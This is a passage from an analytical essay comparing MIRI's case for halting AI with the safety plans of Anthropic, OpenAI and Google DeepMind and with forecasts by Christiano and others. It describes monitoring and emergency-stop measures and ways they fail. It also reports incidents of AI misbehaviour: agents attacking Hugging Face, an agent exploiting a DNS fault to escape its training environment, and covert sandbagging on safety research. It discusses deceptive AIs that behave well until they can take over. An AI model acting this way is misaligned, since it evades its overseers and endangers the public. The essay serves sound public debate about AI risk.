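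MIRI could use the same example as evidence for its own view, since the researchers understood the fault only after it had appeared, in a model too weak to do much harm. Amodei himself thinks training probably contains a vast number of such traps, some of which may become evident only when it is too late. He is still less pessimistic than MIRI. He thinks the danger is real because models behave strangely for many reasons, some of this behaviour will persist, and some of what persists will be destructive. But he does not think first principles make the danger inevitable, or even probable.

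### The estimate from Anthropic's own alignment lead

Evan Hubinger, whose distinction between outer and inner alignment MIRI borrowed, now leads alignment work at Anthropic. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company, warning that AI developers sincerely think their work might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the risk above 10% within ten years.

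The best comparison is with Soares's ten-year estimate of more than 50%, because MIRI's figure of more than 90% has no deadline. Soares's lower limit is five times the other man's.

Despite that gap, Hubinger's estimate is high enough to support MIRI's treaty under the argument Scher and colleagues make, which is that governments accept no other activity with even a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who shares that estimate can still consistently work at Anthropic if they think that no halt is coming or that the risk would be higher without the company. Whether they are right depends on what Anthropic changes by taking part, as well as on the size of the risk.

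### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

At the start of 2026 Amodei favoured modest laws requiring companies to disclose their risks, with stronger rules to follow if stronger evidence appeared. By September he had decided that AI companies must slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

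His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. Amodei then proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI would build the next AI without people. MIRI's treaty is also meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, but it would ban large training runs. Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training better models but take longer over each.

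The two sides also want the extra time for different purposes. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to study current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then could not deceive or scheme well enough to be worth studying. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, expect a halt to last perhaps decades.

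If Amodei is right that models became worth studying only recently and could do catastrophic damage within a year, researchers have little time to learn from them safely. That is a good reason to lengthen this period, but it also gives MIRI grounds to ask why anyone should expect a year or two to be enough, particularly if some faults appear only in systems that are already too strong to stop.

In the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe that companies could not build it safely, he writes, "we would stop". He does not say what evidence would convince the company of this.

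In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if others did not, reasoning that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe if others carried on. After OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month later Amodei wrote that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, had happened at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if the attack had been its own.

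Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, a view Mowshowitz calls the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". The criticism seems right about the opening of Amodei's essay. Amodei gives better evidence in his earlier account of how Claude's behaviour responds to careful training, but that evidence concerns models that could not take over the world.

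### OpenAI: contain the model and stop when something breaks

OpenAI relies less than Amodei does on models having good character. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company handles a model from training to release. In it, OpenAI concedes that alignment alone cannot yet be trusted to prevent harm, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That comes close to accepting MIRI's third premise for present models. OpenAI therefore puts several barriers around a model, so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm or alert somebody.

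OpenAI moves a model through three stages, with a safety review before each move. During research, the model stays on isolated computers with no live internet connection. Employees then use it for ordinary work, and finally OpenAI releases it to the public. The second stage adds risk because the model can now reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI calls this a major change in the danger, and from then on relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

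The company arrived at these rules through a series of interruptions in 2026.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What it wanted before going on |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stronger isolation for each kind of work |
| Summer, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold | Tighter security, wider monitoring and, for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
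| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The cause of a new leak, and two further barriers |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Better behaviour than the model had shown |

The August measures followed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires adequate safeguards for a model at that level while it is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company introduced, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts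 is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

The September leak tested the system. An agent that was supposed to be practising searches found a fault in the training environment's DNS, the service that turns website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face about a week after the break-in. The company has since built a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

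For an AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, the speed MIRI uses in its thought experiment, 35 seconds would amount to about four days, and two and a half hours would amount to nearly three years. Present models do not work at anything like that speed, so these figures exaggerate the danger from them, but they show why MIRI puts little faith in an emergency stop that depends on somebody noticing a problem.

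Several barriers are much better than one only if they fail independently. If four barriers did so and each missed one attack in ten, only one attack in 10,000 would get past them all. An AI that could falsify the records used by both the monitors and the investigators would defeat two barriers at once. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to attack its own barriers, which should expose some shared faults. It also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so more of its safety will depend on AIs that MIRI would not trust.

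### Safety cases and the shelved model

In September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally become safety cases, which are organised, evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable, like those engineers produce for aircraft and nuclear plants. The company calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that such rigour is hard to achieve for AI because new behaviour emerges at each new level of ability.

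A safety case requires the developer to show that a training run is safe enough, instead of requiring critics to show that it is dangerous. MIRI should welcome that, and if regulators applied the standard strictly, it might stop superintelligence as effectively as a ban. Nuclear engineers can write safety cases because physicists know how a reactor behaves near its limits. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can test an AI's conduct once it has a real chance to take over, nobody could write an honest safety case for such an AI. In practice, much would then depend on what OpenAI did if it could not write one.

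OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra offers some evidence. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. MIRI draws this connection in its second premise, arguing that the persistence that makes an AI useful also makes it more likely to push past limits its developers set.

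OpenAI does hold models back, at some disadvantage to itself, but the delays have been short. The autumn pause lasted less than two weeks, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI sees such pauses as part of how a developer learns, while MIRI thinks this method works only until the first failure that nobody can stop.

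OpenAI's leaders also decide for themselves when the evidence is good enough. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, they can reject the recommendations of an internal advisory group, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The company has since proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). These limits would rise as developers showed that their safeguards worked. The first check would assess how well people could monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a company would pass.

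### Google DeepMind: progress without large jumps

Google DeepMind set out its approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan, Alexander Matt Turner and colleagues. The paper treats human extinction as a clear example of the severe harms Google DeepMind wants to prevent, but gives no probability for it. It mainly discusses AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. That is well short of superintelligence, though Shah and his colleagues see no reason for AI to stop improving at that level.

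Shah and colleagues' most important assumption for a comparison with MIRI is approximate continuity, meaning that AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly when the computing power and research effort behind them rise gradually. If so, developers can test each safety method on slightly stronger systems each time and discover where it stops working. Shah and colleagues accept that they would very probably have missed some major problem if AI went in a single step from chatbots to something that could replace all human workers.

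This assumption allows for fast progress, and they think AI might accelerate progress by automating research. If each unit of research effort brought the same small improvement as before, but automated researchers raised the total effort tenfold, a year's progress would take about five weeks. No single step would be larger, but the people checking the results would have five weeks to do what used to take a year, though AI might speed up their work as well.

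MIRI can accept approximate continuity and still expect disaster, since an AI's abilities could grow in small steps until it can take over. Continuity lets Google DeepMind practise on systems that are not quite capable of taking over. This practice helps a great deal if an AI's behaviour changes as smoothly as its abilities do. But if a misaligned AI behaves well until it can take over, its behaviour could change abruptly even though its abilities grew gradually.

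The company plans two lines of defence against this possibility. It tries to train an aligned model, partly by having AIs help human judges find flaws in other AIs' answers. It also designs the surrounding system as if the model were an untrustworthy employee, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly.

Another of its techniques bears on MIRI's claim that long tasks require dangerous persistence. If an AI writes tests for a piece of software and then writes the software, ordinary training might reward it for making the tests too easy, because the software would then pass. Google DeepMind's researchers instead reward each step according to whether an overseer thinks it is a good one, not what it later leads to. They call this myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, because the AI looks only one step ahead while the human considers the longer term. The AI then has no reason to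 learn elaborate plots that its overseers do not understand.

The method also gives an AI no incentive to learn brilliant plans that people do not understand. Yudkowsky argues that if people can fully foresee an AI's plans in a field, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. He would expect a company using this method to lose to one that let its AI plan freely. The method may still be very useful for AIs about as good as human experts, the main subject of the 2025 paper.

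The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) said that the company would pause deployment or further development, or take other precautions, if a model approached a dangerous level of ability before the right protections were ready. Trent reports that Hassabis agreed within hours with Amodei's September call to slow down. Like the other two companies, Google DeepMind treats a stop as a response to a particular warning. MIRI wants to stop before any such warning because it does not expect the decisive one to arrive in time.

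### The argument for taking part in the race

Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* that researchers need access to the most advanced models because some dangers do not appear in smaller ones. If so, a safety organisation that refuses to build such models, or to work with the companies that do, will study the wrong systems. All three companies rely on some version of this argument.

Amodei adds that a careful company improves the others, which he calls a "race to the top". When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. He thinks the overall risk would be higher if Anthropic had stayed out. Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, but he admits that his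 influence is greatest when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

Whether a careful company should join the race depends on how much its care reduces the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a superintelligence built by a careless company has a 40% chance of causing extinction and one built by a careful company has a 10% chance. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 40% to 25%. Joining would be worthwhile even if the extra competition added several percentage points of risk. If the chances are instead 94% and 90%, which is nearer to MIRI's view, joining lowers the risk only from 94% to 92%. A small loss of time, or a slightly smaller chance of a treaty, would outweigh that gain.

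MIRI believes that participation does this kind of harm. In its view, a company that warns of extinction but builds the technology anyway reassures governments that someone responsible is in charge, and its products give rivals something to catch up with. OpenAI began in 2015 partly as an alternative to Google's control of advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety. Each new company added another strong competitor. The companies can reply that AI would have advanced without them and that the public knows far more about the dangers because they published what went wrong.

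MIRI's other answer, the argument about the first critical try, would hold even if the race did no harm. MIRI argues that access to the most advanced models helps only to the extent that what researchers learn from them also applies to the first system able to take over.

The fear that less careful developers would pull ahead is an argument against one company stopping alone. It is much weaker against MIRI's proposal, which would require rivals to stop too. OpenAI in effect concedes this when it asks for shared limits, arguing that a company that holds back by itself may fall behind its competitors. A company that rejects a worldwide halt also has to argue that governments could not achieve one, or that the benefits of continuing are worth the risk.

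Amodei says both, and events in 2026 partly support him. In September President Donald Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. But when the leaders of these three companies call a halt infeasible, part of the obstacle is one they could help to remove. The companies have a good deal of influence in Washington, and a treaty would be easier to reach if they asked for one.

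### What the companies stand to gain

A company that sells AI has an interest in concluding that it should keep building it. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic called for slower progress while it was ahead of its competitors, preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He takes Amodei's worry seriously but does not want the industry to police itself. Trent, more harshly, says that slowing the "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but protects the leading companies from new competitors.

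These are good reasons to check what the companies say, especially some of their claims. Commercial interest gives Anthropic a motive to believe that it can build AI safely, and Amodei offers less evidence for that claim than for his others. But OpenAI has no obvious commercial motive to publish the failures of its own containment, or to add monitoring that increases its use of computing power by a fifth. Nor does having a motive to make a claim show that the claim is false. Experiments, whoever pays for them, can test whether models learn humanlike characters and whether a method tested on one model works on the next.

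If outside evaluators had the same access as employees, people would not have to rely as much on what the companies say. Evaluators could check whether a company ran the tests it described and whether managers overruled their safety staff. But they could study only existing models, so they could not find out whether the test results would apply to a superintelligence.

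## Researchers who share the fear but not the near-certainty

MIRI and the independent researchers closest to it also disagree about whether lessons from today's models will apply to a superintelligence. These researchers accept that AI could kill everyone. Some expect dangerous systems within a year or two, and several now want development to pause. But they think people can learn more than MIRI expects before anyone builds an AI able to take over, so they are less sure that humanity will fail.

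Paul Christiano is among the best known of these researchers. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, led alignment work at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later headed the US government's AI Safety Institute. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave his latest forecasts as a private citizen.

### Christiano's answer to *AGI ruin*

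Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replied to Yudkowsky's list of lethalities with 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement, most of them stated without much argument. The main ones are:

| Question | Where he agrees with Yudkowsky | Where he disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI take over? | Powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup | Before any AI can easily overpower everyone, weaker AIs will have transformed research or killed people in "more boring ways" |
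| Can people learn by trial and error? | Alignment has to work on the first critical try | Earlier experiments and failures can teach researchers a lot |
| How fast will AI improve? | AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it in a few years | AI will get better at improving itself gradually, with no crucial threshold |
| Can AI help with alignment? | No current plan is likely to work without a lot of revision | AI will be useful for alignment research before it is catastrophically dangerous |
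| How hard is alignment? | Rewarding an AI for something does not generally make it want that thing | Nobody knows yet, because society has put so little effort into the problem |

Christiano does not think MIRI's failures show that alignment is nearly impossible. MIRI could not find a mathematical description of an AI that accepts correction, but he thinks MIRI would also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

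Christiano also answers Yudkowsky's argument that many problems will first appear after AIs have learned to hide them. He thinks researchers can study deception in advance. Solving it would let them find the other problems and work on them, and if they fail to solve it, people will die however many other problems there are. He therefore thinks the number of hidden problems has little effect on the overall odds.

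Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that conceals its abilities while it waits for a chance to strike. Christiano replies that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and that this training will weed out AIs that hold back. He therefore expects people to see a slightly weaker version of any dangerous ability first. But training can weed out poor work only where developers can recognise it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the risk of relying too heavily on Christiano's argument, since its covert underperformance on safety research grew during reinforcement learning.

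MIRI has since moved closer to Christiano on politics, and now puts much of its effort into seeking a treaty. In 2022 Yudkowsky was still discussing a "pivotal act", in which someone would use a powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Christiano objected that a company with that much power could also impose a new world order, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political influence was much more likely to work than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival implied.

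Other researchers shared many of these objections. One commenter agreed with almost all of Christiano's reply, and another had privately written a similar list. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would keep such a list private and said that people who thought they had solutions should talk.

### What Christiano said in November 2026

Four years later, Christiano sounded much more alarmed. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, and began by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and a US president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

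Christiano gave further estimates in an interview that Patel (2026) published a few days later as *Paul Christiano*. Each estimate depends on how fast the companies develop AI.

| What would happen | Within | Assumption about speed | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligence | 1 year | Companies do not slow down | About one in three |
| AI takes over | 1 year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
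| AI takes over | 1 year | Companies go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| AI takes over | 3 years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |

None of these estimates is a probability of extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, but he considers the loss of human self-determination terrible even if they survive. He also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, though the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below half.

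Christiano's figures imply considerable pessimism about alignment. With development at full speed, he puts the chance of superintelligence within the year at about 33% and the chance of an AI takeover at significantly more than 10%. If only a superintelligence could take over that soon, one built in such haste would have a significantly more than 30% chance of doing so before the year ended. That is still far from MIRI's near-certainty, but it excludes the risk of a takeover in later years.

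Paul Christiano used to give lower numbers. In an older interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he discussed a figure of about 10% for the share of the future's expected value that might be lost because of AI. He agreed that many people who worried about AI would put it higher. He now gives a similar figure for the chance of an AI takeover in a single year.

Christiano's account of how things would go wrong has changed much less. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, it is very close to what Christiano might have said in 2016. Christiano is now alarmed that AI is automating more of AI research, and he says the past three to six months have looked roughly as he would expect shortly before something very bad.

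Christiano therefore wants companies to slow down immediately, until they have "the infrastructure to slow down later". *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that this means not training GPT-7 or other bigger and smarter models for now. His main reason is that by the time a company saw its very powerful AI going wrong and stopped, somebody might already have stolen the system or the methods for building it. The United States would then have to choose between continuing something it thought unsafe and stopping while a rival went ahead.

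In the interview, Christiano argued that the companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Such a pause would address the main weakness of MIRI's fixed limit on training compute.

He also worries that an AI could make itself harder to stop by recruiting human allies and setting people against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing its power. Officials might hesitate to use MIRI's proposed off switch, or people might resist its use, if nobody could agree on what was happening.

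Christiano and MIRI now recommend similar first steps, but they would pause AI development for different lengths of time. Christiano's pause could end once companies had good security and could slow down when they needed to, while MIRI's would last until researchers had solved alignment. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AIs will find the answer during the intelligence explosion, a hope MIRI does not share.

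### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the speed of takeoff

In 2008, before OpenAI was founded, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would become powerful. The debate took place on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for at the time. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) mentions a second debate in 2011, hosted by the trading firm Jane Street.

Yudkowsky argued that an intelligence explosion would be unlike anything in economic history. He thought a single project might go from ordinary to too powerful to stop before the rest of the world could respond, which people in the debate called "foom". He compared this with the leap from chimpanzees to humans.

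Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small improvements by different firms, which trade with one another and copy good ideas. He expected AI to develop the same way, so that no single project would outrun everyone else combined. He still thought the world economy, which doubles roughly every fifteen years, might one day double in months or even weeks. But much of the world would speed up together, so a newly powerful AI would face others nearly as capable.

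The record so far is mixed. Yudkowsky expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry, which Christiano counts against him. But a few general training methods have produced systems that can write, program and prove theorems, which fits poorly with Hanson's view that AI would need a huge stock of separately developed knowledge and tools.

The word "gradual" can also mislead, because such a takeoff might still be extremely fast. In 2018 Christiano proposed a way to tell the two views apart. On the gradual view, which he held, the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. In such a takeoff, people would see enormous changes before AI became powerful enough to double the economy in a year.

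A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that AI might improve gradually and predictably until it could do research by itself, then jump to superintelligence. In that case, it would be hard to stop at a system that could do research but was not yet much more competent than people. Plans to use AI researchers as a defence against later, more dangerous AIs depend on being able to stop there.

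### What people could learn from weaker systems

Like Google DeepMind, Christiano hopes people can learn from systems that misbehave but cannot yet take over. He points out that researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, and know that they cannot yet meet their own standards for understanding AI systems. By the time one AI became dangerous enough to take over, other capable AIs would also exist, and people could use them for research and defence.

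Christiano expects these AIs to help with alignment as well as make AI more capable. In 2022 he wrote that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could probably speed up alignment research greatly too. That time may be close. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If alignment research has not sped up by a similar amount, Christiano's hope will look much weaker.

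MIRI's reply applies even if AI ability grows gradually. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 30 and a failed takeover at 0. It does best to cooperate while its chance of a successful takeover is below 30%, and to attack once the chance is higher. If that chance starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, people will see about two and a half years of good behaviour and then an attack.

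This example assumes that the AI judges its chances correctly. Real AIs would make mistakes, and different models would take different risks, so some would probably try too early and fail. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although they already had the answers they needed to pass their test. Mistakes like this give people a chance to learn. But if developers only train away the clumsy behaviour they catch, they may end up with AIs that are more careful about when they misbehave.

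Practice also takes time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI goes through ten useful stages on the way to superintelligence. People would have nearly five months to study each stage if the whole process took four years, but only about 18 days if it took six months. At the faster speed, AI would pass through three stages in the 54 days OpenAI took to discover its agents' activity online.

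Christiano now takes this possibility seriously. Gibbs reports that he described AI going from having fairly moderate effects to being "superhuman" in just a few months. The intermediate systems he placed some of his hope in would still exist, but people might not have enough time to learn from them. This is a good reason for someone with his views to want a pause.

### Two reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

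Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, thinks the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a sudden takeoff, which the book hardly defends. She writes in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, that the idea gets two sentences in the introduction. Yet it plays a major role in the story of Sable, and she thinks it also underlies the claim that humanity gets only one real attempt at alignment. In her view, that claim assumes superintelligence will be so unlike existing AIs that studying them can teach people nothing useful.

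Collier reports that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her review, said he did not believe his arguments depended on a fast takeoff. She disagrees. Without some radical break, she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

Yudkowsky is right that an AI could improve steadily and still turn on people once it could win. Collier's objection is stronger against the book's confidence than against that possibility. If AI improves without a sudden jump, people will have time to study systems that are nearly as dangerous, and MIRI needs a further reason to be almost sure they will not learn enough. The example of an AI that waits for a 30% chance of winning shows how people could fail to learn enough, but not that they would fail more than nine times in ten.

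Collier also objects to the book's argument that AIs will have strange values because developers "grow" them instead of designing them. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AIs by hand and expected an AI's values to change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. Both arguments could be good, but it is fair to ask what discovery about AI would have made MIRI less worried, since such a large change in the technology did not.

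The disagreement also affects policy. Collier says the strict chip controls the book proposes follow from specific beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that other AIs cannot monitor or counter. Someone who expects several competing AIs to grow more capable over years has more reason to invest in monitoring, testing and defensive AI systems.

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of the effective altruism movement, made similar criticisms in his review that month. He thought the book relied on a weak analogy with evolution and an unstated assumption that AI progress would make a sudden leap. He also said it confused misalignment with catastrophic misalignment. An AI might flatter people or cheat on tests, for example, without aiming to overthrow humanity.

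Yudkowsky and Soares's general answer to this last point is that small differences in what an AI wants matter much more as the AI gains power, as in MIRI's example of junk food. But people have not abandoned everything else they value for junk food, so an imperfect AI might still care enough about people to leave some alive.

### Forecasts for the next year

METR's November report led many people to revise their forecasts, including Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In August 2026, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) reported that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Less than three months later, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made two much more alarming predictions.

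The first forecast is that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The second forecast is a 35–65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and neither includes a probability that it will take over or kill anyone.

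METR thought about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic might be due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even their most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They admit they do not know exactly why their model was wrong.

Their new methods also give different dates. One version of the model gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while extending the trend in how much AI speeds up employees' work gives mid-2028. METR estimates Anthropic's overall speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. A forecast this sensitive to one uncertain measurement could easily change again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, expects very fast progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

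Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, responded to the AI Futures Project's forecast with an estimate of harm. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him as saying there is a "maybe 20%" chance that misalignment will prevent people from living normally within a year. This could be because they are dead or enslaved, or because of related damage such as a major war or the release of biological weapons. His estimate includes many outcomes in which most people survive, so he must put the chance of extinction within a year below 20%.

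Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research, develops ways to get useful work from AIs safely even if they are misaligned.

The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or greatly slow the development of the most advanced AI. Lifland and colleagues write that, ideally, the whole industry would pause first and governments would then reach an international agreement. They do not think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they fear that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. Like Christiano, they expect that China could steal the methods for building such an AI.

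Their preferred long-term plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is less restrictive than MIRI's. According to Wennerberg, it would slow development so that people could solve alignment and then build superintelligence in 2040. The group also describes a "Plan S", which would shut development down, but considers it unrealistic. MIRI would not set a date for building superintelligence, because it doubts that anyone can predict when alignment will be solved.

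When Kokotajlo and Erdil debated in November, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Patel reports that they nevertheless agreed the United States should stop antagonising China if the world was likely to need a treaty.

### How small disagreements multiply

Two people can think every step of MIRI's argument is more likely than not and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence by present methods. For everyone to die, three things might have to be true:

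1. The AI has goals that conflict with human survival.
2. It gains control of the world.
3. It then kills everyone, instead of leaving some people alive.

Suppose two people treat the three premises as independent. If the first gives each premise a 95% chance, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If the second gives each a 60% chance, it is 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60, or about 22%. The first thinks extinction very likely and the second thinks it fairly unlikely, although neither has rejected any premise.

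But multiplying the probabilities in this way is correct only if learning that one premise is true would not change the probability of the others. Each premise after the first should get the probability it would have if the earlier ones were true. MIRI's premises are linked, partly because each depends on how far the AI surpasses people. A much cleverer AI would be harder to align, more likely to win a conflict with people and less likely to need human help afterwards.

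Suppose there is a 50% chance that the gap between AI and people will be huge. If it is, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is not, each has a 30% chance. Each premise still has a 60% chance overall. But the chance that all three are true is half of 0.90³ plus half of 0.30³, or about 38%, well above the 22% from multiplying the three 60% chances together.

If three premises each have a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from zero to 60%, depending on how the premises are linked. If each has a 95% chance, the range is only 85% to 95%. The links therefore matter a great deal to someone who is unsure of the premises, but hardly at all to someone who finds each one nearly certain.

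Critics can also make an argument look weak by dividing it into many steps. If ten steps are independent and each is 90% likely, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. That chance could be much higher if the later steps become almost certain once the earlier ones are true.

Optimists have to be equally careful about assuming independence. Christiano points out that there may be several ways to solve alignment and only one needs to work. If three methods each had a 40% chance and succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would work would be about 78%. But if all three depended on the same assumption, such as that what works on weaker AIs will still work on a superintelligence, they might succeed or fail together, in which case the chance would be only 40%.

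## How the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and protest groups differ from MIRI

People who disagree this much about the odds of extinction can still campaign together if they don't have to agree on a probability. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that such people could all support. The Future of Life Institute and several protest groups also want governments to hold back advanced AI. Some of their demands are close to MIRI's, but few depend on being nearly certain of extinction, as MIRI is, and some of the campaigns are mostly about other harms.

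### A sentence for people with very different odds

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, professors at Chinese universities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed the statement.

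In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the Center said people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It hoped a short statement would make this easier.

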